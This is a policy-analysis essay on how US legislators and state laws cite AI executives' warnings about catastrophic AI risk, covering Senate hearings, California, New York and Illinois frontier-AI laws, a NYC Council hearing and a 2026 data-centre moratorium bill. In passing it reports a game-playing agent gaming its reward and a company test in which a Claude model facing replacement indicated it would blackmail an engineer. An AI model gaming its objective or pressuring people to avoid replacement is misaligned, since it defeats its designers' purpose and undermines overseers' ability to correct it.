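| Should the government approve powerful models before release? | Yes; an agency should license them and be able to withdraw the licence | A heavy-handed approval process "would be disastrous" |
| Where should safety standards come from? | A licensing scheme with specific tests and independent audits | The industry first; a government body could adopt them later |
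| Are new rules needed? | Yes, for models above a threshold | Some policy is good, but "it is easy for it to go too far" |
| How serious are the dangers? | The industry could "cause significant harm to the world" | AI calls for "humility and some caution" |

Altman did reverse his position, but Cruz's wording made the reversal look more clear-cut than it was. Cruz called the process heavy-handed when he asked about it, and few people would defend a process described that way. Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 1047 required a government's approval before release. The licence that Altman had proposed to the Senate was much closer to what Cruz described, but Cruz did not mention it.

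Altman's reasons also had little to do with safety reviews. He said that American companies would fall behind if the law limited the data they could train on, if they could not build data centres and make chips at home, or if rules kept them from making the products people want. He came closest to explaining his objection to approval when he said he was nervous about the government setting standards before the industry had worked them out.

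Reporters then overstated Altman's answer. Tech Policy Press summarised him as calling it disastrous to require "AI developers to vet their systems before rolling them out". Cruz had asked about government approval, and OpenAI was already testing its own models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its systems. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) correctly reported that Altman had rejected prior government approval and had endorsed licensing two years before, when another party was in power.

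Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, challenged Cruz's question, saying he did not think anybody, even on his side of the dais, was proposing "European style preapproval". He asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". He did not elaborate, and Schatz moved on to labels for AI-generated images. Moran, another committee member, had co-sponsored the pre-deployment testing bill less than five months earlier. In Mowshowitz's account, he asked about personal data, cyberattacks and rural internet connections.

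No senator read Altman's old warnings back to him. Tim Sheehy of Montana joked that he worried about "Terminator and Skynet" but slept better knowing that the witnesses were "behind the wheel". When John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked about the singularity, the point at which AI might start improving itself beyond human understanding, Altman said it felt like a new era of history and was tremendously exciting. Lisa Blunt Rochester asked about OpenAI's commitment to the promises in its charter (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, 2025). Gary Peters of Michigan reminded Altman that he had privately said AI could eliminate 70 per cent of jobs or more. Altman did not dispute the number, and said that putting AI tools in people's hands early would smooth the transition.

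In a written question after the hearing, Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, quoted Altman's forecast that AI would become capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Wicker was worried about left-wing bias in chatbots and asked whether the law should ban such persuasion. In 2023, Altman had given Ossoff persuasion as his first example of an ability that should require a licence. This time he answered that OpenAI's systems had "robust guardrails" and that the company designed them not to have an agenda. He did not mention licensing or say whether he favoured a ban.

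Brad Smith of Microsoft had also supported licences for advanced models at the September 2023 hearing. In 2025 he agreed with Altman and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels". But at the end of the 2025 hearing he said that the federal government should lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". He may have objected mainly to states imposing such requirements.

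The witnesses' answers let Cruz tell colleagues that the industry's best-known executive, who had asked for a licence, thought prior approval would be a disaster. Afterwards he presented an American defeat as the catastrophe Congress had to prevent, telling Fox News Digital that it would be "catastrophic" to lose the race to China (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

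### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz ended by asking the witnesses whether they would support a "10-year learning period" for state AI laws or some other form of preemption (federal law overriding state law). Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". The other three witnesses also wanted federal leadership.

Within days, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill. It barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", with exceptions for some laws, such as those that made it easier to deploy AI. The moratorium included no federal safety rules, so it went further than the witnesses had endorsed. Mowshowitz compared it to offering the states nothing in exchange for their laws.

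Amodei opposed the moratorium in a June opinion article for the *New York Times*. He called a ten-year ban too blunt for such a fast-changing technology, and asked Congress to make frontier developers publish how they test their models and reduce risks. Opponents and supporters of the moratorium could now each quote an executive who had signed the extinction statement.

The House passed the budget bill in May with the moratorium in it. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so it would qualify for a budget bill. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

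The margin is weaker evidence of concern about AI safety than it seems. Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise collapsed. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy, which Tennessee law already did. Republican governors had written to the Senate majority leader on 27 June to defend their states' powers. A senator could join this coalition without having heard of the extinction statement, and most of the public argument was about harms that states were already regulating.

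The idea came back in September, when a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on state AI laws. Its chair, Darrell Issa of California, said that Americans innovate, the Chinese duplicate and Europeans regulate, and that his own state now rivalled Europe at regulating. He counted about a thousand bills across the fifty states. He also quoted Vice President Vance and put his Paris speech into the record. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026) lists the speech along with the governors' letter. The four witnesses came from universities and think tanks, and none ran an AI developer.

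Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued against preemption without mentioning catastrophe. He pointed out that states make law through their courts as well as their legislatures. Under this common law, people can usually sue a company whose carelessness injured them, even if no statute covers the product. Johnson cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked injured patients' lawsuits. He feared that an AI moratorium would do the same. He also acknowledged parents in the room whose families had allegedly been harmed by chatbots.

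He said himself that whether he was right would depend on the wording. But the comparison helps his case more than he claimed. In *Riegel*, patients lost their lawsuits because the FDA had reviewed and approved the device, which required the manufacturer to show that it was reasonably safe. Under the proposed moratorium, people might have lost their lawsuits without any such review.

### Two bills, and one mention of Altman

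Eleven days after Issa's hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It has no findings but includes a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that, like findings, creates no duties. The statement says that AI presents opportunities and significant risks to national security, public safety, civil liberties and jobs, and that the country needs a testing programme as AI approaches human-level abilities. The bill cites no executive, insider, scientist or open letter, although witnesses had supplied plenty of quotable warnings during two and a half years of hearings.

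The operative provisions are strict in one respect and mild in another:

- The Department of Energy would run a programme to test advanced AI systems, partly in secret, including against people trying to break their safeguards.
- Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).
- A developer that did not comply could not release its system, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.
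- Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly with licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A developer would have to submit to the tests but would not have to pass them. If the department found a model dangerous, it would send the developer a report, but nothing in the bill would let it block the release for that reason. The government would still have to make the case for stopping it. The senators' 2023 framework had gone further by proposing a licence.

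Still, the possibility of human extinction now appeared in the part of a bill that creates duties. The department would have to help Congress determine whether AI could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity", and propose responses that might include nationalisation. The stated purpose was to base regulation on "empirical testing", the kind of evidence Lofgren and Newsom had asked for when they objected to SB 1047.

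Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, did name executives. His office's web page, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, is undated but must be from September 2025 or later, since it describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as recent, and that book came out in the middle of that month. Sherman's bill would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into how to detect and prevent AI systems that develop goals of their own. He consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and does not work for an AI developer.

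Sherman cites Altman's prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years. Altman's prediction is about speed, and Sherman adds the danger with his own comparison to the Neanderthals, who fared badly when a more intelligent species arrived. He also writes that Musk and others wanted to pause AI research for six months because of the risk of "self-aware" AI, but the pause letter did not mention self-awareness and covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

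Sherman also accuses the industry of spending heavily "to convince us that AI is benign", a few lines after citing Altman. The accusation and the citation are consistent if Altman is honest about where the technology is going but his company neglects the consequences. Sherman's remedy is modest for so large a threat. He wants to spend a few million dollars on research, would impose no duties on developers, and thinks a future pause is unlikely.

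### Sacks accuses Anthropic

The capture argument gained its most powerful advocate in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark compared himself to a child who is scared of shapes in the dark. In the usual story, the child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark wrote that people who turn on the light today see AI, which he called "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature.

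David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. A week later, Amodei published a statement defending the company. He wrote that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no interest in harming them, and that SB 53, the California law it had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also listed areas of agreement with the administration, including a defence contract worth up to $200 million.

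The exemption is Amodei's best point, because a safety law that leaves out nearly every start-up is a poor way to keep start-ups down. His argument about customers is weaker, because a company can want many small customers and few small competitors. Sacks could have answered that the thresholds may fall, and that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic sell to cautious businesses with or without regulation. Neither answer shows that Clark was pretending to be afraid. If fear was a strategy, it had by then hurt the company by drawing a public attack from the White House.

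### Did they learn, or did the warning become too costly?

Altman told Schatz that he had changed his position because experience had made him more afraid of bad rules. That explanation has some merit. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, and the catastrophe had not happened. Mowshowitz paraphrases Altman as telling Schmitt that European rules had delayed the release of OpenAI's products there. Amodei had also retreated, from supporting compulsory tests to supporting published safety plans.

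The less flattering explanation is that companies risked nothing by asking for regulation while no one was likely to grant it. OpenAI had lobbied against strict rules in Brussels in 2022, before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, and it opposed SB 1047 when the bill came close to passing. Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington. The change of government can't fully explain the shift, because OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 dates from August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

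Both explanations can leave out that Altman changed his mind about the remedy but, as far as anyone can tell, still believes in the danger. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he still listed loss of control over AI among his fears. A lawmaker can therefore fairly quote his old warnings to show that the risk is serious, but misrepresents him by citing him in support of licensing without giving the date.

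Some of the evidence that would separate the two explanations already exists. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, three months after the hearing, and no American law had ever required a licence for a model, so Altman could not have learned from experience of either that safety rules do harm. He could have been thinking of other European laws, such as those on privacy, or of forecasts. He also told Cruz that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had alarmed Washington that January, was "not a huge deal", so China was not obviously the reason he changed his mind.

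If Altman had only come to doubt the timing of regulation, he should have become more interested in it as models approached the thresholds he had set. In 2023 he told Hirono that licences were for systems approaching AGI, and he gave Ossoff the example of a model that could help create novel biological agents. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) still describes AGI as OpenAI's mission. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and, as a precaution, treated it as highly capable in biology, meaning that it might help a novice make a known biological weapon. That is close to the example he gave Ossoff, though not identical, and he did not renew his call for licences.

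Congress can subpoena OpenAI's internal memos from 2023 to 2025, which might show whether the company had studied how a licence would affect safety or only how it would affect release dates. A senator could also have asked Altman, under a Democratic or a Republican chair, which fact had changed his mind and what a model would have to be able to do for him to return to his earlier view.

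## State laws of 2025 and 2026: from executives' warnings to expert reports and company policies

While Congress argued over whether to stop states from regulating AI, three states passed laws on the most capable AI models. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws make large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. They don't require a licence or proof that a model is safe.

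The findings in the California and New York laws do not name any executive. Drafters may have preferred independent experts' reports and AI companies' published safety policies to executives' predictions. The legislative files support part of this explanation.

### What the three laws contain

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 16 paragraphs | 10 paragraphs | Unconfirmed |
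| What they say about catastrophic risk | Advanced AI could pose it through misuse or malfunction; examples are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control | Advanced AI could pose it; no examples | Unconfirmed |
| Whom they cite | The California Report and the group behind it; testimony to the Legislature; developers' voluntary safety policies | Developers' voluntary safety policies | Unconfirmed |
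| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check on the safety plan | None required | A new state office, but no compulsory audit | Independent audit every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

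AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, describes the danger cautiously. It says "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", but not whose concern it is. The operative provisions define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Because these thresholds are far below human extinction, a court applying the law would never have to consider whether AI could end humanity.

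New York's law changed more before enactment. The version that both houses passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, has no findings. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains that it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In January 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, introduced an amendment that replaced those provisions with a text much closer to California's. The amendment added findings about the danger, removed the ban on release, and set a far lower maximum penalty.

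The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of its findings from California, including the hope that AI will improve wildfire forecasting. Each state declares that it is "leading the world" in AI innovation. New York left out California's examples of catastrophic risk and its references to expert reports and hearings.

The amended law goes further than California's in some ways. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state only if it files a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and pays a share of the new office's costs. This resembles the registration that Altman offered as an alternative to a licence in his 2023 written testimony.

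The summary of Illinois's SB 315 in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) goes straight from definitions to duties without mentioning findings, but such summaries often leave them out. A related House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, has findings that open with words from California's. SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

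### What the California Report contributed

Wiener's timing suggests that he was waiting for expert advice. When he first added AI provisions to SB 53 in early 2025, he included whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster but no duty to report on safety. *The RAISE Act* (2025), an article by the state legislation tracking firm MultiState, said he was widely expected to add safety rules once Newsom's experts made their recommendations. Those experts published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and by September the bill contained the safety rules.

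At least two of the report's recommendations are reflected in SB 53's operative provisions, while no executive's forecast had a comparable effect on the law. The experts advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. SB 53 accordingly excludes risks from information that anyone can find in much the same form elsewhere. The experts also recommended combining compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents and allows members of the public to report them too.

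*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, also quotes the report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. The comparison only partly fits AI executives, who have publicised the danger of their products. But a general warning reveals little about what a company has found in its own tests, which is the information the experts wanted policymakers to have.

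Wiener also had a political reason to rely on the report. Newsom had asked for evidence-based rules when he vetoed SB 1047, and he would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned. The bill's findings call the report "the Governor's California Report". Fei-Fei Li, one of the three people who led the work, had opposed SB 1047, so industry critics could not easily dismiss the report as the work of alarmists.

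### How a company policy becomes a duty

The California and New York legislatures relied on what AI companies did rather than on what their executives expected to happen. California's findings state that the major developers have already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report enough to protect the public. New York copied this almost word for word.

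A company policy is easier to turn into a legal duty than a prediction is, because the policy names an action. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A law cannot require anyone to carry out that prediction, and an auditor could only wait to see whether it came true. But if a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that exceeds a stated score until certain safeguards are in place, a legislature can order the company to publish that promise and keep it. An auditor can then compare the test results with the stated score and check whether the safeguards were ready on the day of release.

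Illinois is the first state to require audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, SB 315 will make them pay for an annual audit of whether they comply with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Akerman loosely compares SB 315 to securities law, since the state makes companies disclose information without judging which models are good or bad. California's SB 53 also once included audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them to meet opponents' objections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

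The drawback is that each company writes its own standard. California's staff acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company that promises little can comply easily, and it can weaken its plan later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Even an Illinois auditor might confirm only that a developer followed a poor plan. The developer has to show that it followed its plan, which is much easier than showing that its model is safe.

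California and New York also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule is clearly aimed at false reassurance, but it might also cover a company that exaggerated a danger to impress customers. A court would have to decide whether a chief executive's remark in an interview counts as a statement by the company. The good-faith exception probably protects honest forecasts.

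### Evidence that executives' warnings still mattered

In 2025, California began to cite expert advice in the law itself. The earlier findings of SB 1047 had named no executives, and Wiener had been pointing to the companies' voluntary commitments since 2024. This record does not support the explanation's assumption that drafters once relied on executives' predictions and then stopped.

The Assembly committee's staff also still cited executives in their background material. To show that human-level AI might be close, they wrote that Altman had said AGI could be "a few thousand days" away. Altman had actually made a stronger claim, that *superintelligence* might arrive by then, though he added that it might take longer. The staff's source for Amodei's view that AGI could come sooner was a website's collection of predictions by technology executives, not anything he had written. They also mentioned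 experts who doubted that such milestones were near or even attainable.

The same staff quoted the extinction statement when they discussed loss of control. They wrote that loss of control was one of the concerns that had led "several hundred AI experts", including heads of major AI companies, to sign it. That is probably true of many signatories, but the statement gives no reasons. Staff also left out the statement's second half, on pandemics and nuclear war, and counted company heads among the experts. In 2024, Senate staff had printed the whole statement and listed the company heads separately from the researchers. Different committees wrote the two analyses, so these differences may be weak evidence of a change in the Legislature's thinking.

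Staff cited Amodei more effectively when they described something he had seen. As a researcher, he had worked on a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Although this was only a game, it shows how a machine can pursue the goal it was given in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. Other researchers can repeat the experiment.

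Most of the analysis relied on evidence of this kind, some of which came from the companies' own test reports. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. In New York, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. These are also statements by AI companies about catastrophic risk, but they describe tests, so an outsider with access to the model could check them.

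Lawmakers can drop the caveats when they quote expert reports, just as they do with executives' warnings. Gounardes quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led, on biological attacks and "society losing control" over AI, but did not mention that experts disagreed about these risks. California's staff used the same report and described loss of control as a subject of "ongoing scientific inquiry and debate".

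New York's amended findings only partly fit the explanation, since they cite company policies but no expert report. Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had relied on the California Report and Bengio's report in their press releases, so they evidently valued both. The findings may omit the California Report because a New York law citing a report to California's governor would have looked odd.

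There is no known state legislative finding from 2025 or 2026 that quotes an executive by name. One could easily have been missed, since MultiState was tracking 781 AI bills in 47 states by early March 2025.

### Sponsors quote the executives anyway

Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. In his sponsor's memorandum, he wrote that companies building "one of the most promising and dangerous technologies" needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who raise concerns, and disclose major security incidents. The passages MultiState quotes from the memorandum do not rely on anyone's prediction. Bores also said that the bill "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all".

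Bores and Gounardes cited Altman while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. At the Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Altman had said that AI's biological capabilities were becoming "quite significant" and that OpenAI kept trying to "flash the warning lights", but "the world is not taking us seriously". On 31 July, the sponsors quoted these words accurately in a press release headed "Sam Altman is Right" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025) and wrote that "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now".

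The words the sponsors quoted contain a warning but no request for a law, and less than three months earlier Altman had told the Senate that a heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous. The RAISE Act did not require government approval, so he could have supported it without contradicting himself, but the sponsors did not quote him supporting it. They also listed developers with scientists and international bodies as "the people who know AI best", without mentioning the developers' commercial interest.

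Three weeks later, the sponsors cited the companies' conduct instead. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, called the claim that developers could not follow such rules "always a lie". The companies' agreement is good evidence that the duties were feasible, since companies rarely commit to what they cannot do, but it does not prove that the objectors had lied, because many of them represented smaller developers that had not signed the code.

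In a Transformer opinion article, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores explained why voluntary policies might not last. He cited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on the competition between them. If one company spends six months testing a model and a rival spends three, he argued, the rival launches first and wins customers, so the careful company cuts its own testing next time. "Merely acknowledging these outcomes does not prevent them," he wrote of the catastrophes that developers had said were possible. His argument draws on executives' first-hand knowledge of commercial pressure, and it gives a reason to make a company's promises binding even when the company is sincere.

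### Who fought the bills, and how

Anthropic supported SB 53. Chamber of Progress, which had called the dangers that motivated SB 1047 speculative fiction, opposed this bill too, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it. His concessions may explain why the fight was milder than in 2024.

In New York, opponents mostly argued about who should be responsible for harm. Hedger (2025) wrote to Hochul for the trade association NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, saying that the bill had "noble intentions" but would add to a patchwork of state rules and put liability on the wrong people. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, feared the bill would harm New York's standing as a centre of AI. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill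 to the governor's desk*, the Alliance's members argued that nobody can foresee every harmful use of a model and that companies would withhold their best models from the state. The amendment answered much of this objection by dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models. A developer can publish its own safety plan without predicting everything others will do with its model.

Opponents also quoted AI companies. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, cited a complaint by Anthropic's Jack Clark that some key definitions were "overly broad/unclear". Clark's remark carried weight because Anthropic usually favoured regulation. But he was criticising the drafting, and a legislator who agreed with him could respond by writing better definitions.

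The most expensive opposition was to Bores himself. In November 2025, while he was running for Congress, he became the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported him, described the super PAC as a $100 million committee funded by AI executives, and presented the attack as proof that he was a champion of AI safety. The committee's early donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Bores had been quoting OpenAI's chief executive in support of his bill, and within four months a committee partly funded by the company's president was campaigning against him. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation does not show what OpenAI thought of the law.

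Illinois legislators were less divided. LegiScan classifies SB 315 as broadly bipartisan, and the state's Senate Republicans published a neutral explanation of it. Pritzker praised "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" when he signed the bill, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

### The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

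On 5 October 2026 Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Logan Graham of Anthropic, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* calls them executives, but none of them ran a company. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after she threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena.

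Former employees gave the gravest warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, said that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also described companies releasing products quickly and fixing them later, an approach he thought suitable for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built. As with the OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024, his account of what he saw at work deserves more weight than his estimate of the odds. When Menin asked how to balance caution against competition with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, replied that China was "not our only potential adversary". He said American companies might be building another by developing AI that does not share human aims.

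Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Dwyer said she did not know whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent and did not think it mattered, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She added that developers should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people will be able to control it, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin called the response "flippant at best".

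Dwyer had a point about the number, since nobody can calculate it reliably. But her last sentence was far more useful to a legislator than a percentage would have been, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer before training begins, which no state law does. She did not say who should judge whether the case was strong enough. A council member could have asked to see OpenAI's case for the models it was already training.

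Menin also quoted Altman, who had said in an interview Politico published the day before that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". She asked the companies why the public should accept that trade. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit. Blumenthal had quoted Altman in 2023 to show that AI was dangerous, but Menin used his words to show that he was willing to let other people bear some of the danger.

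The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reported that industry representatives had called for more oversight by local governments. KSAT instead reported that the former employees wanted more oversight and that the companies were merely open to some of the council's ideas. Graham said Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for states and cities, while Friend asked for a federal framework.

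The council was considering bills that would make companies disclose information about AI tools, give whistleblowers a share of fines, create a city-run "kill switch" and require third-party approval for AI systems in the city. The approval rule would come closest to Dwyer's standard, depending on what a developer had to show to get approval, but it would cover only the use of AI in one city, not the training of models elsewhere. City councils in California and Illinois have less room to pass similar rules for frontier models, because SB 53 and SB 315 restrict local regulation.

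## The AI Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026: executives named in a bill's findings

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that names the heads of most leading AI developers in its opening section. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026, S. 4214) would stop construction of AI data centres, the large computer facilities that train and run AI models. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill with him.

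The bill has two findings. In the first, which lists ten people, Congress would declare that "leading experts and industry leaders have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. In the second, which has six entries, it would declare that the heads of the main AI developers, among others, "have called for regulation and reasonable pauses".

Under the operative provisions, nobody could begin, continue or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that expressly ended the moratorium and ensured all of the following:

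- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent it from displacing them and through a public share in the companies' wealth.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities can approve or reject them.

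The first condition would put the burden of proof on developers, as American law does for new medicines. But S. 4214 would only halt construction until a later law created an approval system.

### Ten warnings, most of them about jobs

The table compares each entry in the first finding with the words or events behind it.

| Person | Original | Subject | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
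| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Post on X, October 2025; talk at MIT, October 2014 | Jobs; the danger of AI in general | He compared future work to growing your own vegetables; the 2014 remark predates xAI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Essay, January 2026 | Jobs; whether humanity is ready for powerful AI | He also expected faster growth and scientific progress |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | *Guardian* interview, August 2025 | Size and speed of change | He said "maybe" 10 times faster |
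| Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | *New York Times* report, October 2025 | A business plan | Amazon hoped to avoid hiring 600,000 people, not to replace that many existing workers |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | Television talk show, February 2025 | Jobs | His words were "Not for most things" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | *Financial Times* interview, February 2026 | Jobs | He said most "tasks", not most work |
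| Jim Farley, head of Ford | Aspen Ideas Festival, June 2025 | Jobs | He said "workers", not "jobs" |
| Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle | Meeting with financial analysts, September 2024 | Surveillance | "Surveillance state" is the sponsors' description |
| Geoffrey Hinton, outside scientist | Several interviews since December 2024 | Human extinction | He has called his estimate a gut feeling |
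| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Online post, July 2025 | A business plan | He compared the site to a significant part of Manhattan, not all of it |

Six of the ten entries deal wholly or partly with jobs. Sanders evidently considers mass unemployment a catastrophe, and a legislature could reasonably agree with him. But he put these forecasts under the same heading as Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Hinton is the only person in the bill who gives a probability of extinction, and he does not run an AI developer. Among the executives, Musk and Amodei come closest to his warning. Musk talks of "summoning the demon", and Amodei doubts that humanity is mature enough to handle the power it is about to receive.

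According to the findings, Bezos reportedly pushed his staff to imagine a fully automated Amazon, and Zuckerberg is building a very large data centre in Louisiana. Both men may be doing something that worries Sanders, but neither warned that it would lead to disaster. Ellison was recommending constant recording when he told analysts that it would improve the behaviour of police and citizens. His company sells the databases that could store the recordings.

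Most of the wording changes are small, but several make a forecast bleaker or more certain. The change to Suleyman's words matters most, because an accountant can keep her job even if a machine does most of her tasks. The bill quotes Gates as saying "won't be needed for most things", but that wording is closer to a news headline about his interview than to anything he said. Musk was responding to the news about Amazon's plans when he predicted that robots will replace all jobs, so two of the ten entries trace back to the same newspaper report.

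The bill omits the extinction statement, although Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman all signed it and are named in the findings. The statement is short enough to quote in a bill, and Fortune (2023) reprinted it in full. It would have supported a finding about catastrophe much better than Farley's views on office work do. The sponsors instead listed the personal fortunes of five of the executives, starting with Musk's $826.6 billion.

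### Who called for a pause?

The second finding is more relevant to a moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, gives the months for three of the remarks in the next table.

| Speaker | Original | What the speaker wanted | Does the entry keep the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Talk at the SXSW festival, March 2018 | Regulatory oversight | None to keep; he did not ask for a pause |
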